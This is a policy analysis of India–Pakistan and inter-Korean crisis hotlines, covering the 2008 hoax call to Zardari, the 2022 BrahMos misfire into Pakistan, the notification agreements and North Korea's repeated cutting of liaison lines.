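The Kargil conflict is the only war in which the prime ministers are reported to have used their line. Sethi writes that Atal Bihari Vajpayee, then India's prime minister, called Sharif more than once early in the fighting to tell him how India saw the situation and what it was doing. She does not date the calls or say how Sharif answered.

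The calls did not end the war. *Crisis Prevention and Management in South Asia* (Cervasio, Wheeler and McClafferty, 2024) recounts how US President Bill Clinton pressed Sharif in person to withdraw. It quotes Strobe Talbott, then US deputy secretary of state, who wrote that Vajpayee and Sharif "did not realize how close they were to the brink" of nuclear war. Indian and Pakistani experts tend to find such language alarmist, but if Talbott was right, the two leaders talked directly during a war without either grasping how dangerous it was.

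The 2019 crisis began when a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian troops at Pulwama in Kashmir. India bombed what it said was a militant training camp at Balakot, inside Pakistan. On 27 February the two air forces fought over Kashmir, and Pakistan captured an Indian pilot. That evening Pakistan's high commissioner in Delhi told Ajay Bisaria, his Indian counterpart, that Prime Minister Imran Khan wanted to speak to Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Modi's office replied that he "was not available at this hour" and that Khan could send any urgent message through Bisaria. Wheeler and colleagues take this from Bisaria's memoir.

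However, Ajit Doval, India's national security adviser, did speak over a secure line that evening to Asim Munir, then head of Pakistan's military intelligence service, the ISI. Doval told him that India's fight was with militant groups on Pakistani soil and that it was prepared to escalate, according to unnamed Reuters sources cited in the South China Morning Post's *Kashmir conflict*. A Pakistani minister and a Western diplomat separately confirmed a specific Indian threat to fire six missiles but did not say who had made it. Pakistan said it would answer any missiles with many more, according to the Daily Times' *India Pakistan threatened to unleash missiles at each other*. An Indian official denied knowing of any such threat, according to The Pioneer's *India rejects report of missile threat to Pak during tension*.

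Jaffrey and Wheeler (2025), in *Why a hotline is needed to help bring India and Pakistan back*, argue that the lack of a trusted channel brought the two countries closer than ever to a missile exchange in 2019. The word "trusted" is important because a secure line did exist. Two powerful men used it that night, and by Reuters' account India used it to threaten Pakistan. The private threat may still have been useful, because it showed Pakistan where India's limits were without committing Modi in public. A better telephone would not have changed Doval's message, and Modi could have taken Khan's call on any telephone.

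In May 2025 the reported contacts were between the two countries' national security advisers. Pakistan had just appointed Asim Malik, the serving head of the ISI, and Doval still held the Indian post. After India's first strikes, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, was asked whether the two men had spoken and said, "Yes there has been contact between the two" (Dawn's *FM Dar confirms contact between Pak-India NSAs after overnight escalation* (2025)). He then told Reuters that the contact was between their offices and that the DGMO line was also working, according to Dawn's *Contacts established between national security advisers of Pakistan and India* (2025). Pakistan's ambassador in Washington said the contact was at the level of the national security councils and added, "but then this escalation", according to The Sun Malaysia's *Pakistan's US ambassador says India, Pakistan have had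 contact*.

It is unclear whether Doval and Malik themselves talked, and Dar, Pakistan's foreign minister, did not disclose what anyone discussed. The contact did not stop the fighting. Dar later said he learned that India was ready for a ceasefire from Rubio, the US secretary of state, who called him at 8:15 am on 10 May (UNI's *Ceasefire contact process with India continuing successfully*), a few hours before the DGMOs fixed the terms. India says Pakistan asked for a ceasefire first.

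Political contact remained rare afterwards. At the end of that year, India's foreign minister shook hands with the speaker of Pakistan's National Assembly at a funeral in Dhaka. The Assembly called the handshake the first significant high-level contact initiated by India since the conflict, according to The News' *NA Speaker Ayaz Sadiq Indian FM Jaishankar meet in Dhaka*.

### The hoax call of November 2008

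On the evening of Friday 28 November 2008, while gunmen were still holding out in Mumbai, a man telephoned the office of Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and introduced himself as Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister. According to Dawn, which broke the story a week later, some of Zardari's senior staff put the call through without the usual checks because they thought the situation was too tense for them. Zardari was conciliatory, but the caller threatened military action unless Pakistan acted immediately against those behind the attack.

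Pakistan's air force went to its highest alert, and jets flew patrols with live ammunition. The prime minister hurried back to Islamabad from Lahore. A top security official told journalists that tens of thousands of troops might move from the Afghan border to the Indian one. This went on for about 24 hours.

US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice helped to clear up the confusion by phoning the real Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask why he had threatened Pakistan. He said he had telephoned only one Pakistani that Friday, Foreign Minister Shah Mehmood Qureshi, and that the conversation had been cordial. Qureshi later confirmed this. Although Qureshi was in Delhi and had just had this friendly talk with Mukherjee, Islamabad reacted to the supposed threat by sending the air force chief's plane to bring him home early.

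Pakistan's government disputed that anyone had skipped the checks. Information Minister Sherry Rehman said that staff had verified the call and that the caller ID showed an official number of the Indian foreign ministry. Dawn pointed out that she avoided the question of whether the caller was really Mukherjee. Mukherjee said the call was a hoax and that he had first heard of it from "third countries" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *India dismisses hoax call claim*, 2008).

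An Indian foreign ministry official added to the confusion on 1 December by telling American diplomats that Mukherjee had called Zardari. She corrected herself only two days later. The US ambassador suspected that she had seen talking points prepared in case Zardari rang and had wrongly concluded that a call took place. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari* describes this from leaked US cables. It also cites a later report in Dawn that the hoax caller was Omar Saeed Shaikh, a militant using a mobile phone in his Karachi prison cell.

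### How to check who is calling

The impostor also tried to reach Rice, but American checks stopped him. Zardari's staff had a procedure too. A Pakistani official told Dawn that the staff should have written down the number and message, consulted the foreign ministry, involved the high commission and then called back.

Calling back is a strong check if the staff dial a number they already hold. A caller who fakes his caller ID changes what the recipient's phone displays, but he does not receive the return call. If Zardari's staff had hung up and dialled the foreign ministry in Delhi, they would have reached the real ministry. Dialling a number the caller gave them would have connected them to him again.

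Even a correct number might not have been enough, because the Indian official who wrongly confirmed the call to the Americans could have made the same mistake with Pakistan. Whoever calls back therefore has to reach the supposed caller, or someone who was in the room with him.

As another safeguard, the two sides could exchange identical lists of numbered code words in advance, by hand. The person who answers names a number, the caller reads out the word beside it, and both cross it off. An impostor who has listened to earlier calls still won't know the right word, because no word is used twice. But somebody has to replace the lists and keep them near the telephone, and staff who waive one check in an emergency may waive this one too.

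It also helps to know the operator on the other end. An officer on the Tuesday call, for instance, can ask about something that came up the week before. Zardari had no such familiarity with Mukherjee. According to the leaked cables, the two had met informally that May but had never spoken on the phone.

Voice cloning weakens the most natural of these checks, recognising the speaker. Software can now imitate a voice from recordings, and foreign ministers have hours of recordings in public. Wheeler and colleagues count deepfakes of Indian and Pakistani officials among the reasons the May 2025 crisis was hard to navigate. Those deepfakes were aimed at the public, but the same technique would work on a telephone. The impostor in 2008 needed nerve and a plausible manner, and today he could also imitate the right voice. False doubts about real calls may prove just as serious, since a leader who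 regrets a call could claim that it was fake, and a leader who receives a real warning could dismiss it.

A dedicated encrypted line avoids much of this because it connects only two known rooms. It shows which building a call comes from, but not whether the speaker is authorized to say what he says. The governments would still need a rule against ordering higher alert levels on the basis of a single unconfirmed call. In 2008, such a rule would probably have kept the jets on the ground for the half hour or so that a proper check would have taken.

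### Should the prime ministers have a line again?

The main advocates of a leader-to-leader hotline are Nicholas Wheeler, a professor of international relations at the University of Birmingham, and his colleagues at the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), a London think tank. Cervasio and colleagues recommended one in 2024, after discussions with Indian and Pakistani specialists. They argued that without it, leaders struggle to tell real signals from noise, especially amid angry posts on social media.

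Part of Jaffrey and Wheeler's case for a line between leaders is that DGMOs lack the political authority to initiate a ceasefire, as Wheeler and colleagues put it, and calls between leaders might create the will to have one. The other part concerns intentions. An officer can report that his side struck an airfield, but only the leader can say with much credibility that he does not plan to strike another. Jaffrey and Wheeler want the line to be confidential, which seems right, since prime ministers would be at least as tempted as the DGMOs to speak with the public in mind.

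They draw on the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which President Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev came to understand each other's fear of nuclear war through letters, before any hotline existed. The example therefore supports contact between leaders more than it supports a telephone line.

Two crisis games that BASIC ran in Bahrain in February 2026 also complicate the case. Indian and Pakistani participants played two fictional nuclear states, Yellow and Purple, and the organisers did not let outside powers step in. In the second game the two heads of military operations spoke in every round, but the crisis still escalated fast. By the third round the sides had bombed each other's oil refineries and Purple had moved tactical nuclear weapons forward. They agreed on a ceasefire in the fourth, when both thought they could claim a victory at home and some players had begun to fear that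 events were slipping out of control. Even then, Yellow's team discussed whether the ceasefire was a trap and whether to land "one more hit" first.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that talking calms a crisis only if each side understands that its own defensive moves can look like preparations for attack. Their checklist asks anyone sending a message to explain why their side acted, admit that the other side may see the action differently, ask how it does, and then clear up ambiguities and offer reassurance. This is sensible advice, but a duty officer could follow it as easily as a prime minister. The games did not test a leaders' line. Purple's leader considered meeting his counterpart but said afterwards that he dropped the idea because trust was too low.

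That answer points to the biggest objection, that leaders would rarely use the line. In 2019 Modi's office turned Khan down. Taking the call could have looked like weakness weeks before an election, and refusing it did Modi little harm. Jaffrey and Wheeler say that leaders should not see a hotline as a concession, but voters and rival politicians may still see it as one. India and Pakistan have also had this line at least twice and let it lapse at least once. Anyone proposing a third attempt should explain what would keep it in use. The best answer is probably Wheeler and colleagues' recommendation that the two sides regularly use their channels outside crises. For a leaders' line, that could mean a short weekly test between the two private offices.

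There is also some doubt about whom India should call. Pakistan's army has often had more say over war than its prime minister, and Pervez Musharraf, the army chief during the Kargil conflict, overthrew Sharif in October 1999. Later events also point to the army's influence. Doval called the head of the ISI in 2019, and Pakistan made a serving general its national security adviser in 2025.

A false message is also more dangerous at this level. A duty major who receives a threat writes it down and passes it up, so several people have a chance to notice that something is wrong. In 2008 the false threat went straight to the leadership, and the air force was on alert by morning.

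### What each level can do

Only leaders, or people who speak for them, can decide to stop a war, promise restraint, or accept political damage, such as by admitting fault. In South Asia they have seldom done so by talking to each other. Military officers can find out what happened, turn a decision into an order that takes effect at a set hour, and keep up the weekly contact that helps each side recognise an unusual message, but they cannot give assurances about what their government will do next month.

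Security advisers sit between leaders and diplomats. They can reach the prime minister quickly and talk without the public knowing, which may be why India used its adviser in 2019 and both countries used theirs in 2025. Wheeler and colleagues also suggest a hotline between advisers. Judging by the record, it has better prospects than a leaders' line, because it would formalise something close to what the two governments already do when they are frightened.

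Neither leaders nor advisers are likely to have technical knowledge. If a missile goes astray, the first questions are what it was, whether it carried a warhead and whether another might follow. A prime minister would have to ask an officer before answering.

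## The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan in March 2022

On the evening of 9 March 2022, an Indian air force crew accidentally launched a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia. It hit the wall of a house in Mian Channu, a small city in Pakistan's Punjab province, and hurt nobody. It was the first cruise missile from one nuclear-armed state to land in another, according to the Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024). India made no public statement about the launch for two days.

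Pakistan's air force said it tracked the missile for all 406 seconds of its flight, 224 of them over Pakistan, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* (2023). It said the missile took off from Sirsa, in northern India, at 6:43 pm Pakistani time, which is 7:13 pm in India. The missile flew 70 to 80 km over India, turned towards the border and travelled another 124 km at 40,000 feet, according to the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies, an institute in Islamabad. India's defence minister, Rajnath Singh, later confirmed a launch at around 7 pm. The launch site and route remain in dispute, because unnamed Indian officials gave reporters different launch sites and said the missile never changed direction.

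Both governments called the missile unarmed, but it is unclear whether it carried a warhead. Some unnamed Indian officials described a practice version without one. Others told Bloomberg that the missile "didn't arm itself" because it failed to reach its intended destination, which suggests that it carried a warhead. The Indian air force later called it a "combat missile" in court.

### What each government said, and when

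Pakistan spoke first, and on Thursday 10 March its foreign ministry summoned India's top diplomat in Islamabad to protest. That night, more than 24 hours after the impact, the military's spokesman, Major General Babar Iftikhar, held a press conference at which an air force officer showed the missile's track. Iftikhar said the missile was "certainly unarmed" and that he was not attributing any intention to India, which would have to explain what had happened.

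India's defence ministry responded on 11 March with a statement of three short paragraphs. It said that during routine maintenance "a technical malfunction led to the accidental firing of a missile" and called the incident "deeply regrettable", according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022). The ministry ordered an inquiry but did not say what kind of missile it was, where it came from or which service had fired it.

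A day later, Pakistan rejected these "simplistic explanations" and demanded a joint investigation (Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Indian official acceptance of “Accidental Firing” of Missile*, 2022). It also asked India seven questions, one of them about the delay (Aaj News, *Airspace violation*).

India announced the result of its inquiry on 23 August. The air force dismissed three officers, confirmed the missile was a BrahMos, and said the officers' "deviation from the Standard Operating Procedures" had caused the launch. Kadidal (2022), in *India fires three officers for accidental BrahMos launch*, compared this explanation with the ministry's first statement, which had blamed a technical fault. Pakistan called the outcome inadequate and repeated its demand for a joint probe.

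More details became public because one of the three, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. In May 2023 the government told the court that a court martial would have been "inexpedient" in such a sensitive case, according to Scroll.in's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore* (2023). In March 2024 the air force said that the missile's combat connectors, which link it electrically to the launcher, were still attached to a junction box. The inquiry had heard 16 witnesses, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan* (2024).

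Atia Ali Kazmi, research director at another Islamabad institute, quotes the air force's filing at more length. The missiles were loaded on a mobile launcher due to travel by road as part of an inspection. The convoy commander should have made sure that the crew disconnected all the missiles before moving, but did not. The air force said the three officers knew missiles were still connected and failed to stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act". Sharma replied that his training covered only maintenance and that he could not have prevented the launch. He accused two other officers of overriding safety warnings, including a bright red one about firing a live weapon. The air force rejected his account.

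Kazmi concludes that India most likely fired the missile on purpose, because a weapon with so many safeguards could hardly go off by accident. This is not a strong inference, because the filing describes people leaving one safeguard undone and failing to act on what they knew, which is how many accidents with well-protected machines happen.

### The silence

Bloomberg News' *Errant Indian Missile Nearly Led to Pakistan Retaliatory Strike* (2022) is the main source for what happened behind the scenes. Its unnamed sources said that India did not use the hotline between the two armies' top commanders, and that air force officers were instead shutting down missile systems to prevent further launches.

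The same report says that Pakistan prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment suggested that something was wrong. No official confirmed this in the public statements described here, and neither country's military answered Bloomberg's questions. The claim is plausible, since an army will probably prepare some response after a missile lands in its country. But "prepared" could mean anything from opening a file of targets to fuelling a missile, and the sources may have had reasons to make Pakistan look dangerous or restrained.

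Some Indian officials, speaking anonymously to ThePrint, claimed that India had informed the "relevant Pakistani authorities" long before Iftikhar's press conference. They would not say whom India had told or when. Pakistani officials said that no information had come through the military hotline or any other channel, according to the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies. The Wire pointed out that if India had told Pakistan, it would have had good reason to contradict Pakistan's public complaints, but it didn't.

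The claim is therefore probably wrong, or refers to something too informal to have reached anyone who mattered. As far as anyone knows, Pakistan did not call either, though its duty officer could have phoned New Delhi that evening to ask what had landed. The Stimson Center's article faults both countries for not using their hotlines.

### Where a notification can fail

A notification has to pass through six steps before it is useful. Public evidence about this accident is good for the first step but limited for most of the others.

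1. Detect. Someone on the sending side has to notice the event. The crew presumably knew at once that a missile had left the launcher, though if it turned in flight, as Pakistan says, they may not have known where it was going.
2. Confirm. Officers then have to establish enough to have something to say. India's statement used the phrase "It is learnt that the missile landed in an area of Pakistan", which could mean that the ministry found out from Pakistan's press conference. It could also just be how ministries write.
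3. Authorise. Somebody has to decide to tell the other side. The missile belonged to the air force, while the army holds the DGMO line, so the news probably had to travel up one service before it could reach the other. Neither government has said who made the decision, or at what hour.
4. Send. The equipment has to work. The armies' weekly call would have been due the day before, a Tuesday, so a dead line is unlikely.
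5. Receive. The message has to reach someone who can act on it. In 1995 Russian officers took a scientific rocket launched near Norway for a possible American attack, and it later turned out that advance notice of the launch had never made its way up the chain of command in Moscow. If ThePrint's sources were right, something similar may have happened in Pakistan.
6. Interpret. The receiver has to believe it. A government that had attacked on purpose might also say "accident", so the caller needs to offer facts that the other side can check.

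The most likely point of failure is authorisation. The officers who were shutting down other launchers knew within a short time that something had gone badly wrong, and it cannot have taken two days to establish that a missile was missing. Officials had reasons to avoid deciding to tell Pakistan. It meant admitting to a hostile government that India had lost control of one of its best weapons. Money was also involved, since the Philippines had agreed in January to buy BrahMos batteries for $375 million, and its defence ministry asked for an explanation after the incident. This is an inference from timing and motive. A document showing that the news took a day to reach India's defence ministry would place the failure a step earlier, in the reporting of the incident to the ministry.

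If this is right, governments could fix the problem by agreeing in advance on a first message so limited that a duty officer may send it without asking anyone. On 9 March, India might have said, "One of our missiles has crossed your border. We did not mean to launch it. We have shut down the other launchers, and we will call again in an hour." The news about the other launchers would have been the most useful to Pakistan, and according to Bloomberg, India was shutting them down while the hotline went unused.

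Such a message leaves out the cause. Officials often want to wait until they know what went wrong, but waiting did not make India's first explanation accurate. India blamed a technical malfunction after two days and three officers after five months.

### Two agreements that did not apply

India and Pakistan had two agreements on notification that look relevant. Neither clearly obliged India to report this accident.

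The first is the *Agreement on Pre-Notification of Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles*, signed in Islamabad on 3 October 2005. It requires each country to notify the other of any flight test "that it intends to undertake" of a "surface-to-surface ballistic missile" launched from land or sea. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then mostly coasts along an arc, like a thrown stone, while a cruise missile flies under power. The notice must arrive at least three days before a five-day launch window opens, and it goes through foreign ministries and high commissions on a standard form. The planned trajectory must stay at least 40 km from the border.

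The BrahMos was a cruise missile, and India launched it by accident. Several analysts later called for extending the agreement to cruise missile tests. That would be sensible for other reasons, but it would not have covered this launch, because India could not have given three days' notice of an accident.

Kimball (2022), in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*, wrote that India took 48 hours to confirm the misfire "despite" the 2005 agreement. This wording implies a breach, but the delay did not violate the agreement's text. The gap in the agreement's coverage was visible from the start. India tested two air defence missiles on the day of the signing, and Dawn noted at the time that the agreement did not apply to them.

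The second agreement comes closer to covering the missile because it deals with accidents. India and Pakistan signed the *Agreement on Reducing the Risk from Accidents Relating to Nuclear Weapons* in New Delhi on 21 February 2007. In the text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, Article 2 requires each side to notify the other "immediately in the event of any accident relating to nuclear weapons" that could create a risk of radioactive fallout or of nuclear war. Article 3 requires the side that had the accident to act so that the other is less likely to misread it. Article 4 specifies that they use the hotlines between the foreign secretaries and between the DGMOs.

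A further paragraph of Article 2 limits the duty to accidents that may cause an "international transboundary release", and only if that release could matter for radiation safety or "have security implication for the other Party". As the sentence is drafted, the release must have the security implications, so it would be a stretch for Pakistan to argue that a stray missile qualifies because the missile itself has them. Under either reading, the accident must also be one "relating to nuclear weapons". *Cooperative measures to support the Indo-Pak Agreement Reducing Risk from Accidents*, a study by an Indian and a Pakistani analyst, describes the worry behind the agreement as an accidental nuclear detonation that looks like a deliberate attack.

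An unnamed Pakistani official called the BrahMos nuclear-capable, but India treats it as a conventional missile and, according to Bloomberg, keeps its nuclear warheads apart from their delivery systems in peacetime. An Indian officer who read the agreement that night could therefore have decided in good faith that it did not apply. Invoking it would have implied that the BrahMos has a nuclear role, which his government denies. When the trigger for notification depends on the type of weapon involved, a government that sends a notice also classifies the weapon, and it may keep quiet to avoid doing that.

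The agreement may not have been in force when the missile was launched. It runs for five years at a time and continues only if both governments agree. *India responds positively to Pakistan's proposal for extension in the bilateral Agreement* (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2017) reports that they extended it in 2012 and again for 2017 to 2022. Counting from the date of signature, that term ended on 21 February 2022, sixteen days before the launch, and it is unclear whether the governments had renewed it by then. The 2005 agreement avoids this problem by renewing automatically every five years unless a party decides otherwise (Stimson Center, *Agreement Between India And Pakistan On Pre-Notification Of Flight Testing*, 2012).

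However, the gap in the rules does not explain the silence, because no agreement stopped India from calling. In 2011 the armies had used the DGMO line to resolve an incident involving a stray helicopter, without a treaty on helicopters. In February 2021, about a year before the accident, the DGMOs had also promised to use the hotline to "resolve any unforeseen situation or misunderstanding", which would cover an accidental missile launch. But that promise did not give any particular officer a duty to call, and the narrower agreements did not specifically require India to call.

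### Seven minutes, then two days

A telephone warning could not have reached Pakistan's air defences before the missile landed. It would have had to pass from the crew to their base, to air force headquarters, to the army's operations staff, to the duty officer in Rawalpindi and then to the air defences. Five handovers during the missile's 406-second flight would have left about 81 seconds for each, including the time to decide anything. To warn Pakistan before the missile crossed the border, each handover could have taken no more than about 36 seconds. The times per handover are the author's calculations, and the real chain may have been longer.

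A timely warning would not have helped much either. Christopher Clary, a specialist on South Asian security, told Bloomberg that even if Pakistani radar detected the missile, its operators had "only a few minutes or even a few seconds" to coordinate a response. Only India could have stopped the missile, for example with a command to self-destruct in flight. Rajeshwari Rajagopalan of the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, wondered publicly whether the BrahMos had such a mechanism and whether anyone had tried to use it.

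India's opportunity to call came after the impact. At 6:50 pm Pakistan knew that a fast object had come from India and hit a town. India had not told it whether the launch was deliberate, whether more missiles would follow, or whether Indian forces were on alert. Pakistani officers had to guess from radar tracks and wreckage. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some of them were meanwhile preparing a strike. A call at 7:15 or 7:30 would have reached them while they were still deciding and supported the officers who already suspected a mistake.

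A call would have quickly become less useful after that. By the time India issued its statement, Pakistan had analysed the flight, judged the missile unarmed and announced this publicly. India's admission confirmed who was responsible but gave Pakistan's military very little information it could still use.

### Did the silence do any harm?

One could reasonably answer that it did not. Pakistan worked out by itself that the missile was unarmed, nobody fired back, and both governments stayed calm in public. *Not much happened after India's accidental cruise missile launch into Pakistan*, a summary of a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article by CISAC, a Stanford security centre, describes the outcome as "Cool heads prevailed". The Stimson Center's article argues that the accident never became a crisis. The ceasefire of February 2021 was holding, Pakistan was occupied with its Afghan border,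 and India was occupied with its Chinese one.

All of that is true, but most of it was good luck. The accident happened to fall in a quiet month, and the missile could have hit a crowded street or an air base. Pakistan could also track it on radar from start to finish. With poorer radar coverage, or in a tenser week, India's silence would have left Pakistani officers to make more worst-case assumptions.

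In March 2023 the Indian government's lawyer told the Delhi High Court that the accidental launch "could have led to a situation of war", The Wire reported. He was defending the dismissal of an officer, so he had a reason to stress how serious the accident was. He also said that "we stood embarrassed before the international community", which fits the idea that embarrassment contributed to the silence.

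A similar accident has since happened at a more dangerous time, during the fighting of May 2025. General Chauhan, the former chief of defence staff, said in August 2026 that an Indian loitering munition, a drone that circles in search of a target and then crashes into it, had hit Pakistan's Kirana Hills by mistake. According to The Free Press Journal's *Indian Drone Accidentally Hit Pakistan’s Kirana Hills During Operation Sindoor*, many regard the area as an important nuclear-related military site. Chauhan said the drone had failed to find a radar to attack before its flight time ran out. The report does not mention whether India told Pakistan about the mistake. Pakistan might well not have believed such a notice in the middle of an air campaign, which is a reason to build a habit of sending honest notices in calmer times.

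India's silence in 2022 probably did little damage that night, but it lost India some trust. Pakistan was still asking about the "delayed admission" in August, and the delay gave people who already suspected a deliberate launch another reason for their suspicion.

### No new rule, and what one might say

On 14 March 2022 China's foreign ministry spokesman, Zhao Lijian, called on both countries to talk, investigate, share information and set up a way to notify each other of such incidents. Arab News' *China calls on Pakistan, India to launch ‘thorough investigation’* translates the last request as "establish a notification mechanism in time"; another translation has "promptly establish a reporting mechanism". The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, called this response "tepid" for a close ally of Pakistan. Still, it puts Beijing on record in favour of prompt notice of accidents, although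 it was commenting on another country's accident.

Two years later, the two countries had not agreed on any new rule. The Stimson Center's March 2024 article gives reasons why India saw no need for one. India could treat the launch as a single mishap and correct it at home by dismissing the officers and reviewing its procedures. A new agreement would have looked like a concession to Pakistan's criticism, and one on cruise missiles would have put the BrahMos in the same category as India's nuclear-armed ballistic missiles. Singh announced to parliament a review of procedures for "operations, maintenance and inspection", but did not mention whom to call when those procedures fail.

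A rule that covered this accident would have to describe what the neighbour sees. For example, each side could promise to call immediately if one of its missiles, aircraft or drones has crossed, or may have crossed, the border without orders. Nobody would need to decide whether the object was ballistic, nuclear or armed. This rule would produce many calls, because small drones often cross that border. The armies could leave harmless cases for the Tuesday call and call immediately about anything that could be mistaken for an attack.

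The drafters of the US–China AI channel face the same choice. They could require a government to call when an AI system developed or run in its country has got into the other country's networks without permission, instead of defining incidents by the kind of model or by a threat to national security. This rule may be wider than Washington would like, and it would need a threshold to exclude trivial cases.

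The DGMOs' 2021 promise showed that wording alone would not be enough. An agreement could also name the office that has to make the first call and set a time limit, perhaps thirty minutes after its own people learn of the incident. A call within thirty minutes would have come far too late to warn anyone in Mian Channu, but it would have given Rawalpindi an explanation more than a day before Pakistan's generals asked for one on television.

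## The Korean liaison lines that North Korea cuts and restores

In March 2022 India had a working line to Pakistan and, as far as anyone knows, did not use it. North Korea deliberately stops answering its lines when it is angry with South Korea, sometimes for years, and starts again when relations improve or when it wants something. The oldest line between the two countries has been out of use for about 20 of its 55 years.

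### The telephone at Panmunjom

On 20 September 1971, Red Cross delegates from the two Koreas agreed to set up two direct telephone lines at Panmunjom, a village in the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the guarded strip that has separated the two countries since the armistice of 1953. The lines began working two days later. They connect Freedom House, on the southern side, with Panmungak, less than 100 metres away on the northern side. According to *Hotline Between Two Koreas* (Moon and Boo, 2021), the two sides had been without a telephone line for 26 years, since the Soviet army cut the one between Seoul and Haeju in August 1945.

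Officials from Seoul's Unification Ministry, which handles relations with the North, staff the southern end. *The hotlines between North and South Korea* (2018), a post on the website Electrospaces, describes their routine. The South calls on odd dates and the North on even ones. For years the two sides spoke at 9 am and 4 pm on weekdays, except on Monday mornings and shared holidays. When the line reopened in July 2021, they moved the second call to 5 pm, according to Janes, a defence publisher.

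Most calls are short. According to Inquirer News' *What we know about inter-Korean hotlines, unique symbol for testy ties* (2021), officials exchange greetings or brief notices on phones that can't call any other number, and they fax longer documents. To send an official message from either government, a liaison officer calls and reads out a prepared text, which Koreans call a "telephone notice". If a document needs an official seal, the officers arrange to hand it over at the border.

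These officers mostly relay messages rather than discuss them. If the other side asks about a shooting, they have to pass the question to their superiors and wait for an answer.

### Lines for soldiers, ships and spies

Moon and Boo count 50 lines in all, but the number is less impressive than it sounds, since 21 of them exist only to support negotiations. These are the ones that have mattered most:

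- Air traffic controllers have had two lines since 1997, for aircraft passing through the North's airspace.
- The two intelligence services have had one since 2000. Neither government officially admits that it exists.
- The armies opened lines near the west coast in 2002 and the east coast in 2003, and added more in 2005 to prevent naval clashes.
- The maritime authorities got theirs in 2005 and used them for ship permits and for notices about emergency patients.

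The two leaders also got a line in 2018.

Soldiers used the military lines to arrange safe passage across the border, to announce flights into no-fly zones and to exchange information about illegal fishing boats. In February 2020 South Korea's defence ministry said the armies spoke at 9 am and 4 pm every day and also called each other when needed, according to Asia Economy's *Inter-Korean Military Communication Lines and Naval Hotline Operating Normally*. North Korea cut the lines four months later.

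### Ten cuts

The dates below are for the Panmunjom line. Those up to 2018 come from the Electrospaces post, and most of the reasons come from Moon and Boo.

| Cut | Restored | Reason given, or what came just before |
|---|---|---|
| 30 August 1976 | 7 February 1980 | North Korean soldiers had killed two US officers at Panmunjom |
| 24 September 1980 | 29 September, probably 1984 | Talks to prepare a meeting of prime ministers had failed |
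| November 1996 | 14 August 2000 | A North Korean submarine had run aground in the South |
| November 2008 | 25 August 2009 | Seoul had co-sponsored a UN resolution on human rights in the North |
| 26 May 2010 | 12 January 2011 | Seoul had imposed sanctions over the sinking of its warship *Cheonan* |
| 11 March 2013 | 7 June 2013 | UN sanctions after a nuclear test; US–South Korean exercises |
| February 2016 | 3 January 2018 | Seoul had closed the joint industrial complex at Kaesong after another nuclear test |
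| 9 June 2020 | 27 July 2021 | Defectors in the South had sent propaganda leaflets north |
| 10 August 2021 | 4 October 2021 | US–South Korean exercises |
| 7 April 2023 | Not restored | None at first; Seoul had just complained about its buses at Kaesong |

Moon and Boo list seven cuts up to 2020 but leave out the one in 1996. The year the 1980 cut ended is an inference. The Electrospaces post gives the day but not the year, and Moon and Boo say their seven cuts lasted 12 years in total, which is possible only if the 1980 cut lasted about four.

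North Korea made all of these cuts, though South Korea had often suspended something else first, such as trade in 2010 or the Kaesong complex in 2016. The line usually came back as part of a wider political opening. It returned with government talks in 1980 and 2000, and shortly before the Winter Olympics in South Korea in 2018. No restoration in the table followed a purely technical discussion about how to keep the line open during future disputes.

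### From June 2020 to April 2023

On 9 June 2020 North Korea announced that it would cut all channels, and that morning it did not answer the South's calls on the liaison line, the military lines or the ships' radio. A few days later it blew up the building in Kaesong where officials from both sides had worked together. A year on, South Korea's Unification Ministry was still sending a signal tone to the North at 9 every morning, according to Lee Ji-eun's *One Year of Inter-Korean Communication Cutoff*.

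The two leaders had been exchanging letters since April 2021, and they agreed to restore the lines as a first step. The lines reopened at 10 am on 27 July, the anniversary of the armistice, with a three-minute call. An analyst quoted by Michigan Public (2021) thought South Korea was the only country the North could approach without losing face.

The reopened lines worked for two weeks, until the North stopped answering on 10 August as South Korea and the United States prepared their annual summer exercises. The exercises probably don't fully explain the silence, because calls on 27 August, the day after they ended, also went unanswered (noted in Asia Economy's *North Korea Unresponsive to South Korea's Regular Call Attempts*). The North answered again more than five weeks later, at 9 am on 4 October, after a speech by its leader, Kim Jong Un. Three days earlier it had announced a missile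 test, and some experts thought it was trying to extract concessions, according to TRT World's *Two Koreas restore hotline despite North's missile tests*.

The calls then continued for 18 months. On Thursday 6 April 2023, Seoul warned the North to stop using South Korean buses left at Kaesong. On Friday, the North did not answer the 9 am or 5 pm call. Crossing Borders' *North Korea Is Not Taking South Korea's Daily 'Hotline' Calls*, a post by a charity that helps North Koreans, links the silence to this warning. The North was also objecting to military drills at the time, so the buses may have been only part of the reason.

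### The lines in late 2026

The lines were still silent in mid-November 2026, and this cut may be harder to reverse than earlier ones. In March 2026 North Korea amended its constitution to treat the South as a separate state. Cho Han-bum of the government-funded Korea Institute for National Unification in Seoul told VOA that the amendment makes this break different in kind. Earlier cuts happened within a relationship that both sides still recognised.

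Seoul has repeatedly tried to get an answer. In January its unification minister, Chung Dong-young, called for the lines to be restored as a minimum safeguard against accidents. He said it was "extremely abnormal" for the two governments to exchange messages through published statements, according to a Japanese-language report by the South Korean broadcaster KBS. In June President Lee Jae Myung said that every channel had been cut, including the emergency hotlines, and that small clashes still occurred (Xinhua's *S. Korea says all communication channels with DPRK cut off* (2026)). By August he admitted that his approaches to the North could feel like "shouting into an echoless void", according to a Reuters report that Daily Maverick published as *South Korea to revive stalled rail project* (2026).

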